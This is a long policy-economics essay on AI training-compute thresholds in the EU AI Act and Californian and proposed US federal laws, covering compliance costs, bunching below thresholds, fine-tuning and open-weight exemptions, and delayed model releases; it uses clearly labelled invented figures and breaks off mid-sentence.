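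On this reasoning, a first filter should have a low threshold and trigger only a light duty, leaving the heavier duties to a later and better test. The EU's 10^25 threshold comes closer to that than the American 10^26 does, although it triggers more than a notice. The Commission can also designate a model that the threshold misses. Officials in the three American states have no such power, so their threshold has to be accurate on its own, which Heim and Koessler never said it could be. California's government has started to look for ways around this problem. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes a proposal for baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make fewer duties depend on a filter.

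## Who pays for being above, below or near the line

Compute thresholds create three burdens, which fall on different people. A developer above the threshold pays to comply with the law. A developer that keeps its model small to avoid those duties gives up some capability, and its customers get a weaker product. When a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the public bears the harm, or at least does not know how dangerous the model is. Political arguments mostly concern compliance, probably because it is the only one of the three burdens that appears in a company's accounts.

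### The bill for compliance

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) proposed in June as a model for federal law, illustrates what a developer might have to pay for. The company would write, publish and follow a safety framework, make one executive answerable for it, and certify every year that it had complied. It would publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator publicly review it. It would also run a security programme against thieves and disloyal insiders, test its defences regularly, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

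Nearly all of these duties apply to the company rather than to individual models. A developer needs one security programme and one series of risk reports whether it has trained one model above the threshold or ten. The main exception is the system card, which describes a model's tests, abilities and limits. But Anthropic would require a new card only when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards.

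The cost is therefore largely fixed and grows little with model size or the number of users. If it were $20 million a year, an invented figure, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue on compliance, and one with $500 million would spend 4 percent. Security is a partial exception, because Anthropic wants protection to match the damage a theft could do.

The developer initially pays the cost of compliance, but customers may later bear some of it through higher prices. A fixed compliance cost does not make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so a company with real competitors has little scope to raise its prices to recover it. But if the cost keeps new companies out of the market, the remaining ones can charge more, and an established developer could gain more from the weaker competition than it spends on compliance.

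Established developers may also face a smaller extra cost in dollars. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A company that already publishes system cards and a safety policy mainly spends more on legal review and risks a fine if the documents are wrong, while a newcomer also has to hire people to write them.

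Published estimates cover only some of the costs. The estimate most closely tied to a compute threshold comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce office that prepared the reporting rules under Executive Order 14110. In a proposed rule of September 2024, the bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or computing clusters, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year answering its questions. That is about 333 hours per company, or $50,000 if an hour of staff time costs $150. The estimate excludes the cost of testing or securing a model.

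The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act drew its cost estimates from a study that listed the tasks the law would require and multiplied the hours for each by a wage. For a high-risk AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, such as a program that sorts job applications, the Commission put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 and checks on that compliance at another €3,000 to €7,500. A company with no quality-management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. But these estimates predate the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, so they are little help in estimating what a company with a systemic-risk model would pay to meet its duties.

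For such a company, $50,000 is surely too low. A developer that hired ten specialists at $400,000 each and paid an outside evaluator $1 million would spend $5 million a year, not counting security. These figures are invented, but they give a plausible order of magnitude for the calculations below.

The total also depends on how many developers have to pay. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 essay in Transformer, argues that if regulators replaced compute thresholds with judgments of each model's abilities, they would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would be "a death knell for many startups". If a proper test cost $500,000 and developers released 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, testing them all would cost $500 million, while testing only the 30 largest would cost $15 million. A threshold saves smaller companies a great deal compared with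 testing every model, even if it burdens the few just above it.

### A developer that could go either way

A developer near the threshold can avoid compliance by training a slightly smaller model. Whether it should do so depends on how much a larger model is worth to it. A simple example with invented numbers illustrates this choice.

Measure training compute C in units of 10^25 FLOP, so that the threshold is at C = 1. Let each unit cost $50 million. Let the value of a model to its developer be v × ln(C), where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by about 0.69 each time C doubles. The letter v therefore measures how much a developer gains from scale. If v is $100 million, every doubling of compute adds $69 million, whether from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. The developer's profit, in millions of dollars and leaving out a constant that does not affect the choice, is

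v × ln(C) − 50 × C

One more unit of compute adds roughly v ÷ C to the value and 50 to the cost. The developer stops when the two are equal, so its best size is C = v ÷ 50. Compared with stopping at the threshold, training a model of the best size is worth

v × ln(v ÷ 50) − (v − 50)

The results for three imaginary developers are:

| Value of scale, v | Best size, C | Extra value above the threshold | Extra compute cost | Gain from going above |
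|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 1.2 | $10.9 million | $10 million | $0.9 million |
| $100 million | 2 | $69.3 million | $50 million | $19.3 million |
| $1 billion | 20 | $2,996 million | $950 million | $2,046 million |

A developer stays at the threshold when compliance costs more than the gain in the last column. If compliance costs $5 million, only the smallest of the three stays. At $20 million, the middle one stays too. The largest would go above the threshold even if compliance cost a hundred times as much.

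The pressure to scale down therefore falls on developers whose best size is just above the threshold. If compliance costs $1 million, every developer whose best size is between 1 and about 1.2 times the threshold stops at the threshold. At $5 million the range extends to about 1.5 times the threshold, and at $20 million to just over 2. Economists call a jump in cost like this a notch, and they call the resulting cluster of firms just below it bunching. If all developers behaved as in the model, many would train at the threshold and none immediately above it.

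The range shrinks slowly as compliance costs fall, because a developer near its best size loses almost nothing by training a slightly smaller model. For small costs, the width of the range varies roughly with the square root of the cost, so a hundredfold cut makes it only about ten times narrower. In this model, even the $50,000 of paperwork under the American executive order would hold back a developer whose best size was up to 4 percent above the threshold.

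Avoidance can waste nearly as much money as compliance costs. With compliance at $20 million, the developer in the middle row gives up $19.3 million of profit to save $20 million. The $20 million would have paid for tests, reports and security, but nobody gets anything for the $19.3 million, and the regulator's figures for compliance spending do not include it. The developer's customers also lose, since the better model would probably have been worth more to them than they would have paid for it.

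Under the scaling law in Jared Kaplan's 2020 paper, halving training compute raises a model's loss by about 3.5 percent, and cutting it by a sixth raises the loss by less than 1 percent. In these cases, a model kept below the threshold is almost as good as the one the law would have covered, so customers lose little. But it is presumably almost as dangerous too, and the regulator loses oversight of it.

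The results depend heavily on the invented price. The cost test in SB 1047 implied only $10 million for 10^25 operations. At that price, the developer with v = $60 million would train a model of size 6 and gain about $57 million by exceeding the threshold. A compliance cost of $20 million would not deter it. The developers near the threshold would be those with v just above $10 million. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold therefore affects the decisions of smaller and smaller companies.

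In the model, each training run is also a separate decision. But where duties apply to the company as a whole, a developer that already has one model above the threshold gains little by keeping the next one below it, because it has already paid for the security programme and the risk reports. On this reasoning, companies that have never trained a model above the threshold should be the most likely to avoid crossing it.

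### What outsiders are left with

When a model is below the threshold, its developer saves the cost of compliance, and other people carry whatever risk the duties would have removed. A legislature could in principle compare the two. It should cover a model if

p × H × s > K

where p is the yearly chance that the model causes a catastrophe, H is the damage, s is the share of the risk that the duties would prevent, and K is the cost of compliance.

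Suppose compliance costs $5 million and the duties would prevent half of the risk. For a catastrophe of $1 billion, the amount of property damage in SB 53's definition, the duties are worth their cost if the chance is above 1 percent a year. For a catastrophe of $100 billion, the chance only has to be above 1 in 10,000. These numbers are also invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real chance. This uncertainty is a large part of the reason for evaluations, but a model below the threshold may never undergo one.

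Uncertainty is a burden even if no accident happens. A hospital or bank that wants to use such a model may have no system card or independent review to consult. It can trust the developer or test the model itself, but if buyers do their own testing, many will pay for much the same tests. People who never chose to use the model, such as those whose data an attacker steals with its help, have neither option.

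Victims can sue whatever the model's training compute, but they can recover only what the defendant has. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article. A company worth $200 million has at most $200 million to lose, so if its model does $1 billion of damage, the victims or the taxpayers bear the other $800 million. The company therefore has too little reason to be careful. This weakens the case for exempting small companies, which are the least able to pay for a disaster, though they may still deserve an exemption because their models are less dangerous.

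### What French firms and American banks did

Notches are common in other areas of law, and economists have studied them for decades. French labour law is one of the best-known examples. In the years the main studies cover, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, follow a more demanding procedure for collective dismissals, and meet other duties.

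Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied this threshold in a 2016 paper, using records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms falls sharply between 49 and 50 employees. The researchers used a standard economic model, in which better managers run larger firms, to estimate how firm sizes would be distributed without the extra duties, then calculated what cost would explain the difference. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The estimated welfare loss was 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. They concluded that workers lost most, large firms lost somewhat less, and small firms gained.

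François Gourio and Nicolas Roys had reached a much lower figure in 2014. In their model, a firm pays a one-off cost the first time it reaches 50 employees and a small payroll tax afterwards. The values that best fitted the data were a one-off cost of about a year of an average employee's salary and a tax of only 0.04 percent. Removing the duties would have raised output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 percent.

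The two teams disagreed about the damage even though both were explaining the same cluster of firms at 49 employees. Bunching is good evidence that firms avoid a threshold, but the damage depends on how the cost changes as firms grow past it. A tax on every worker affects a firm of 5,000 people far more than a one-off cost does. AI safety duties recur every year, but their cost is mostly fixed, so Gourio and Roys's assumptions are probably the better guide to how the duties affect large developers. The 3.4 percent figure should not be applied to AI in any case, since more than half of it comes from wages that do not adjust.

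Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu compared different official records and attributed much of the cluster of French firms to under-reporting of employee numbers rather than to firms staying small. An AI developer could similarly choose a method of counting compute that puts a finished model below the threshold, and so avoid the duties without giving up any capability.

Banks in the United States face a similar choice over their total assets. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a bank that grew past $10 billion came under the supervision of a new consumer-protection bureau and had to run regular stress tests. Congress relaxed the testing rule in 2018. The bank also lost income from debit cards, because a cap on the fees that banks above the threshold may charge shops cut the average from about 44 cents per payment to 24 cents. A bank whose customers make 50 million debit payments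 a year would therefore lose about $10 million a year by growing from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), by Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao, uses the sizes of American banks to estimate what the Act's thresholds cost. In the paper's model, a bank can keep its assets just below a threshold to escape regulation. The more the actual distribution of bank sizes near a threshold differs from the expected one, the more the regulation must cost. The estimated costs were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates.

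That is a reason to be cautious about any figure an AI company gives for the cost of a law it opposes. It also suggests a better way to estimate the cost, which is to look at how much a company gives up to avoid having to comply.

### No measurements for AI yet

Nobody has published evidence that AI developers cluster just below compute thresholds, and the public data needed for a proper test do not exist. The prediction that they will cluster below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is based on theory and on the behaviour of firms in other industries.

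One obstacle is the small number of cases. France has tens of thousands of firms large enough to study and the United States has thousands of banks, but perhaps only a handful of AI models a year finish training within 20 percent of a given compute threshold. A cluster of three or four models could easily be due to chance.

The figures are also unreliable, since outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or three. If several companies stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations to stay below the EU's threshold, estimates with a twofold error in either direction would range from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, and the cluster would not be visible in the data.

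Even with exact compute totals, a researcher would have to distinguish developers that limited training to avoid the threshold from those that did so to save money. McCandlish's disclosure is not evidence that models bunch just below the threshold, because some of the models took considerably less than 10^26 operations, and a developer trying to avoid the threshold with the smallest possible cut in compute would stop just short of it. Anthropic has also asked lawmakers for a lower threshold, which would be unlikely if it had shrunk its models to escape the existing one.

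The European Commission is in the best position to find out whether developers limit training compute to stay below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to record training compute in their technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, although most open-weight models are exempt. The office could therefore collect totals on both sides of the threshold and compare models that developers planned before the Act with later ones. A cluster just below the threshold would be fairly convincing evidence if it appeared only after the duties began, and only among companies with no other model above the threshold.

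### The dispute over a federal threshold at 10^25

Who pays became a political argument in October 2026. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on X that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces the start of his post.

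Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject in a public letter at the end of November. His proposals have been poorly received outside the company, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Sacks replied on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the rules would reach developers of systems much weaker than the leading models, which take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He also argued that smaller firms and independent developers would find the resulting costs harder to absorb than richer laboratories would.

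The second half of this is sound economics, because compliance costs are mostly fixed. But Sacks's conclusion follows only if the bill covers smaller companies, and Anthropic replies that it does not. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that the rules should apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP from companies that earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A developer with a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, revenue of $100 million and a research budget of $300 million would exceed the compute threshold but have no duties, because it would be below both financial thresholds.

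That wording comes from Anthropic's policy proposal, which is separate from the leaked bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as calling the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. This suggests that the bill also includes the size test, but does not confirm it. 24/7 Wall St. reports that the draft classifies models trained above 10^25 operations as frontier systems, without mentioning revenue or spending. Cimino also said that Anthropic would revise parts of the draft.

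If the bill has both tests, Sacks is wrong about independent developers and most start-ups, at least for now. The companies at risk of being covered are start-ups that have raised enormous sums. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a competitive frontier model now requires billions of dollars, so a handful of promising start-ups arguably could. A company with no product and a research budget of $1.2 billion would be covered because of its spending alone.

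Such a company hardly seems to need protection from a compliance bill of $5 million or even $20 million, which would be at most 1.7 percent of that budget. But the size test does create a new notch. A developer with a model above 10^25 and revenue of $495 million would take on the whole set of duties by earning another $6 million. Anthropic has already moved this line away from smaller companies. Its earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million.

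Anthropic's other reply, made by McCandlish, is that the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. This is plausible, and Anthropic may well have more newly covered models than any other company, but the extra burden would be small. Most of the duties attach to the company, and Anthropic would be covered because of its largest models wherever the threshold was. Covering the smaller ones too would add some evaluation and some system cards, which Anthropic publishes anyway.

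Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to answer. Computing and training methods are both improving, so many more companies will be able to afford a run of 10^25 operations. At $10 million, such a run would already cost only 2 percent of $500 million in revenue. A large software company could then be covered if it earned that much from AI features and decided to train its own model, although it would hardly be a start-up. The framework adjusts the revenue figure for inflation and would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. Those reviews would be important because the AI industry is growing far faster than prices.

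The argument about costs reflects a disagreement about what the law is for. Sacks wants it to cover companies at the frontier, so the threshold would have to rise as the industry advances. Transformer's essay supports a similar approach, on the grounds that new dangers appear first in the largest models and regulators can relax once a generation has proved harmless. Anthropic instead sets the threshold at an amount of compute at which it thinks a model could be dangerous. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so a year later, when better models exist. Defences may have improved by then, but how quickly they improve depends on the danger. Companies can repair software flaws within weeks, while a country may need years to stockpile protective equipment. For biological risks at least, being a hundred times below the frontier in compute is therefore a weak reason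 for an exemption.

Sacks's critics worry that large developers would pay too little. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft lets a developer pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Compliance would then be cheap for every developer above the threshold, large or small, and the public would bear more of the risk.

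The draft could even reduce smaller companies' duties. Hashim reports that it would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. If the federal law kept the size test and overrode these state laws for everyone, a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million and research spending below $1 billion a year could lose its lighter duties under SB 53 without gaining any federal ones.

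## What the line does to start-ups, research, fine-tuning and open-weight release

Supporters of compute thresholds often say that a high one leaves start-ups and universities alone, and this is mostly true of legal duties. SB 1047 implied a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, at which a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million and one of 10^25 costs $10 million. Hardly any university department can spend that much on one model. New York also exempts accredited universities when they do academic research, and the EU AI Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research.

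At the same price for compute, a training run at the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 costs about $100,000, which many start-ups and some laboratories can afford. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23, and another 126 that might be. Small developers do have duties at that level, though these are mostly paperwork.

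### Exempt without being insulated

A developer is legally exempt if a duty does not apply to it, and practically insulated if the law changes nothing for it. The two often go together but don't have to.

Suppose a university laboratory wants a model that can summarise hospital notes. It cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so it downloads an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of notes. By the usual estimate this takes

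6 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

which is about one four-thousandth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The laboratory has none of the duties of a large developer. But the company that trained the original model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it does have them. If that company reacts by keeping the weights of its next model private, by publishing them a year late or by refusing to license them to Europeans, the laboratory loses its starting point. It has spent nothing on compliance and is still worse off because of the law.

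The company has little reason to take this into account, because it collects only a small part of the benefit of an open release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing the weights is worth $3 million to the company in publicity and recruitment, and $40 million to 2,000 laboratories and start-ups, or $20,000 each. If the law adds $5 million to the cost of publishing, the company saves $2 million by keeping the weights private, while the laboratories and start-ups lose $40 million. An estimate of compliance costs would not include that loss.

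The harm to the laboratory depends on what else it can download. DeepSeek trained its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 with a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold, so a laboratory that can use it is partly protected from whatever happens to models above the threshold. But CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that Europe consumes the open-source AI ecosystem while having very little impact on it, and that Chinese models come with weaker safeguards than their American competitors. If American companies held back their models, European laboratories would probably still have something to download, but they would have less choice over how safe it was.

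A law can also change little for a company it covers. Anthropic has duties under SB 53, but says it already did most of what the law requires.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model needs to know whether it legally counts as the developer of the result. The AI Act does not settle this. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

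For an original of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure that Meta gave for its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

At a dollar per 10^18 operations, a modification of that size costs about $13 million. The test becomes more intuitive if one puts the usual estimate on both sides. The modifier trains the same N parameters as the original developer did, so N cancels:

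(6 × N × D_new) ÷ (6 × N × D_original) = D_new ÷ D_original

The modifier therefore becomes a provider if it trains the whole model on more than a third as much text as the original developer used. Meta used about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the limit is about 5.2 trillion, more than 5,000 times the university laboratory's billion tokens.

The Commission chose a relative limit because processing the same extra text takes more computation on a bigger model. A fixed limit would have been stricter for people modifying large models than for those making the same kind of change to small ones.

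The modifier may not know the original total, and may have no way to estimate it. The limit is then a third of whichever legal threshold applies to the original:

- if the original is a systemic-risk model, a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP;
- if it is any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

These substitutes can be much stricter than the real limit, which is a third of the original model's training compute. If Meta had kept its figure for Llama 3.1 405B secret and nobody could estimate it, a modifier of that model would have become a provider at about a quarter of the real limit. For a secret original of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the substitute is a twentieth of the real limit. Large developers usually keep their totals secret, so start-ups that build on their models can modify them less before becoming providers. For a smaller model of unknown compute,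 the substitute limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP corresponds to only about $33,000 of computing.

Even so, very few modifiers are likely to cross any of these limits, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. Those who do cross have to document only their own changes and the new training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that their modified version is one too, so they must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

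The one-third rule protects small fine-tuners well but is less good at identifying the modifications that matter. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Nobody who does that will become a provider under the guidelines, so anticipating it remains the job of the company that published the weights.

The two Californian bills differ in how they treat those who modify existing models. SB 1047 set a separate threshold for them of 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million, which applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. SB 53 has no such threshold. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards training compute, but that mainly stops a developer from splitting its own training into several smaller runs. A frontier developer under SB 53 must itself have used, or intend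 to use, more than 10^26 operations, so an outsider who downloads a model does not have to count the compute used to train it.

| Original model | Further training by an outsider | EU guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Becomes a provider; limit 1.3 × 10^25 | No duties; original below 10^26 | No duties |
| 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | No provider duties; limit 6.7 × 10^25 | Duties, if cost exceeds $10m | No duties |
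| 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Becomes a provider | Duties, if cost exceeds $10m | Duties; outsider's own total exceeds 10^26 |

For an original model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, the European threshold for modifications is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^25. This is close to the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. As original models grow, the European threshold rises with them, whereas SB 1047's was fixed and would have covered modifications that were smaller and smaller relative to the original.

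### The open-source exemption and where it ends

The AI Act exempts providers of some open models from part of the paperwork for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, these providers need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for firms that build on the model, or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about where its data came from.

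To qualify for the exemption, a provider must license the model so that anyone can use, modify and redistribute it without payment, and must publish the parameters along with information about the architecture and use. Offering a free download is not enough. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires very large users to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Excluding non-commercial licences is awkward for academics, who often choose them out of caution. A laboratory that puts a model on the market under a research-only licence can lose an exemption it would have kept by giving the model away to everybody, although a model used only for research may fall outside the Act anyway.

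Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, note that many models are open in practice but perhaps not open enough to qualify. Their think tank, CERRE, lists Amazon and Microsoft among the members that supported the project, but the guidelines clearly support the point.

The exemption ends when a model becomes a systemic-risk model. Crossing 10^25 is therefore a bigger step for an open developer than for a closed one. A closed developer just below the line already keeps technical documentation and informs its business customers, while a qualifying open developer that crosses it has to start doing both as well as taking on testing, incident reports and security.

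Some of those duties are also harder to carry out with open weights. A company can watch for misuse and change the safeguards while a model runs on its own servers, but not once people have downloaded the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models therefore encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict access to a model, as Stan reports, but it cannot retrieve copies already on thousands of computers.

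An exemption for one small developer can also create more work for another. Meyers and colleagues point out that, under the Act, providers of models below the systemic-risk line don't have to monitor their models after release, report serious incidents, or tell the firms that build on their models about such incidents. A start-up that builds a medical product on such a model must still tell the authorities if it has reason to believe the product is dangerous, and it may have to find the cause with little help from the model's provider. If the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the start-up may not even get the standard documentation.

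Developers seem to pay little attention to these rules, at least in public. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched for references to the Act in Hugging Face repository cards, the pages where owners describe their models, datasets and applications. Of more than 4.2 million cards in data collected up to September 2026, 1,394 (0.033 percent) mentioned the Act. Most mentions were short statements that the owner complied or that users were responsible for complying. Only nine cards argued that the Act or some part of it did not apply. One of those owners relied on 10^23 FLOP as a threshold in the Act, but that figure is only an indication in the guidelines.

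Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers rely on the open-source exemption without meeting its conditions. The silence on Hugging Face could equally mean that most owners have nothing to comply with, since much of what people upload is small or narrow. Either way, there is little sign that the community has changed its habits because of the Act.

For the few European research groups that train large open models, copyright appears to be the more immediate problem. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026) describes how copyright restrictions constrain publicly funded consortia that are trying to build open models in the public interest. The copyright duties apply to general-purpose models of any size, so raising the systemic-risk threshold would not help these groups.

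### The quarrel over SB 1047

The fear that duties on large developers would affect everyone downstream was central to the fight over SB 1047 in 2024. In a *Fortune* column that August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers could not predict every use of their models, and that they would pull back and act defensively if the law made them answer for other people's misuse. She expected programmers to hesitate to build on a model that its original developer might have to shut down. She thought universities would suffer most because they depend on open models.

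Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, answered that it applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, so start-ups and academics had no duties. He also cited an amendment that limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. Another he cited, from August 2024, added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, so that almost everyone who adapted an open model would have no obligations.

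Both sides could find support in the bill because some clauses reached further than others. The final text, which AGORA reproduces, defines a full shutdown as stopping a model's training and stopping the copies "controlled by a developer", so Li's worry about a remote off switch had no basis in that version. The duty to protect copies against intruders also covered only those the developer controlled.

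But the central safety duties also covered copies outside the developer's control. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent a covered model and its derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause such harm. An unmodified copy on a stranger's computer counted as a derivative. A company that published its weights would therefore have had to consider what strangers might do with them, and it could not fix a mistake afterwards. Wiener's size limits did not answer Li's argument, because they only determined which developers had duties, and Li was concerned with how those developers would respond.

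The bill gave open developers some relief. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if other software caused it and the model did not materially contribute. The bill was vague about cheap fine-tuning. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for $200. But it also required the developer's safety protocol to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill expressly defined to include removing safeguards. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to reconcile the two provisions.

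The bill was meant to prevent the release of models that really would help people kill thousands, so the fact that it might discourage some releases was not in itself a flaw. The harm Li had in mind comes when a cautious company withholds a safe model because it isn't sure it can prove the model is safe. Nobody knows how often that would have happened. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Llama 3.1 405B was among the largest open-weight models with a published training-compute total, and that total was 38 percent of the threshold. The bill would not have covered it, and any effect would have come with later generations.

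SB 53 removed most of the reason for this dispute. It does not ban the release of risky models or impose a duty of care for copies in other people's hands. Its security provision for large developers applies to *unreleased* model weights, so a company does not break its own framework by publishing them. Developers of open-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations still have to write reports, but these cost about the same whether or not the weights are public.

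### Releases that companies delayed or withheld

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the best evidence on whether regulation keeps models out of a region. It was published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Heim and Koessler wrote their defence of thresholds. GovAI's researchers compared the US, EU and UK dates of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

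Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7 percent in the UK (about 26). The study counted 68 such cases in total. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine others seemed to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

The regulation in question was mostly data-protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays. The EU had extra delays compared with the UK, which has nearly the same data-protection law but no AI Act. The researchers thought a more likely cause than the Act was that European authorities had enforced data-protection law more aggressively and had taken longer to explain how it applied to language models.

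Meta had the worst record, with about 26 percent of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU, and one case shows why the motive matters. In 2024 Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's data-protection authority objected. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, it then decided not to launch its latest multimodal Llama model in Europe, blaming the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Laboratories in the EU lost access to open weights available to laboratories elsewhere, although they had broken no rule and had no duties of their own.

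The compute threshold does not explain that decision well. Meta let Europeans download the text-only Llama 3.1 405B, which used almost four times the EU's threshold. It withheld multimodal models, including one with 11 billion parameters that probably used about a tenth of the threshold. A company trying to avoid duties above 10^25 would have done the reverse. Unlike Llama 3.1 405B, the withheld models could process images, and GovAI found that models for images, audio and video faced greater regulatory barriers than models for text.

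The study found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld from the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. American policy had become the more likely obstacle. Several companies gave their most sensitive models only to selected partners, and US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted Mythos. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* describes a dispute over open weights that now involves export controls, threats of sanctions, European enforcement deadlines and organisations' choice between renting a model and running one on their own machines.

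None of this shows that the AI Act will be harmless in future. Its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers themselves caution that enforcement could still create barriers. Because the dataset compares regions, it also can't capture cases where a company decided not to publish a model's weights anywhere, which was what SB 1047's critics feared most. The dataset covers four large American companies and no start-ups.

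The few signs from elsewhere do not suggest a general retreat from open-weight release. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, through its own service and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The delay lets a company sell access before its competitors can host the same model, which is enough to explain it without a legal reason. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral released its Large 4 model for download in late October. That was almost three months after the Commission's enforcement powers began. A single release is weak evidence of how developers will behave above 10^25, but Mistral did not stop publishing weights when fines became possible.

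One withdrawal does have an explicit link to the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote the owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators from 2022, as saying that it had retired them partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026. The owner, Stability AI, also said that it wanted to tidy up its range of models, which is an ordinary commercial reason for dropping products several years old. The model card for version 2 gives about 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, that makes

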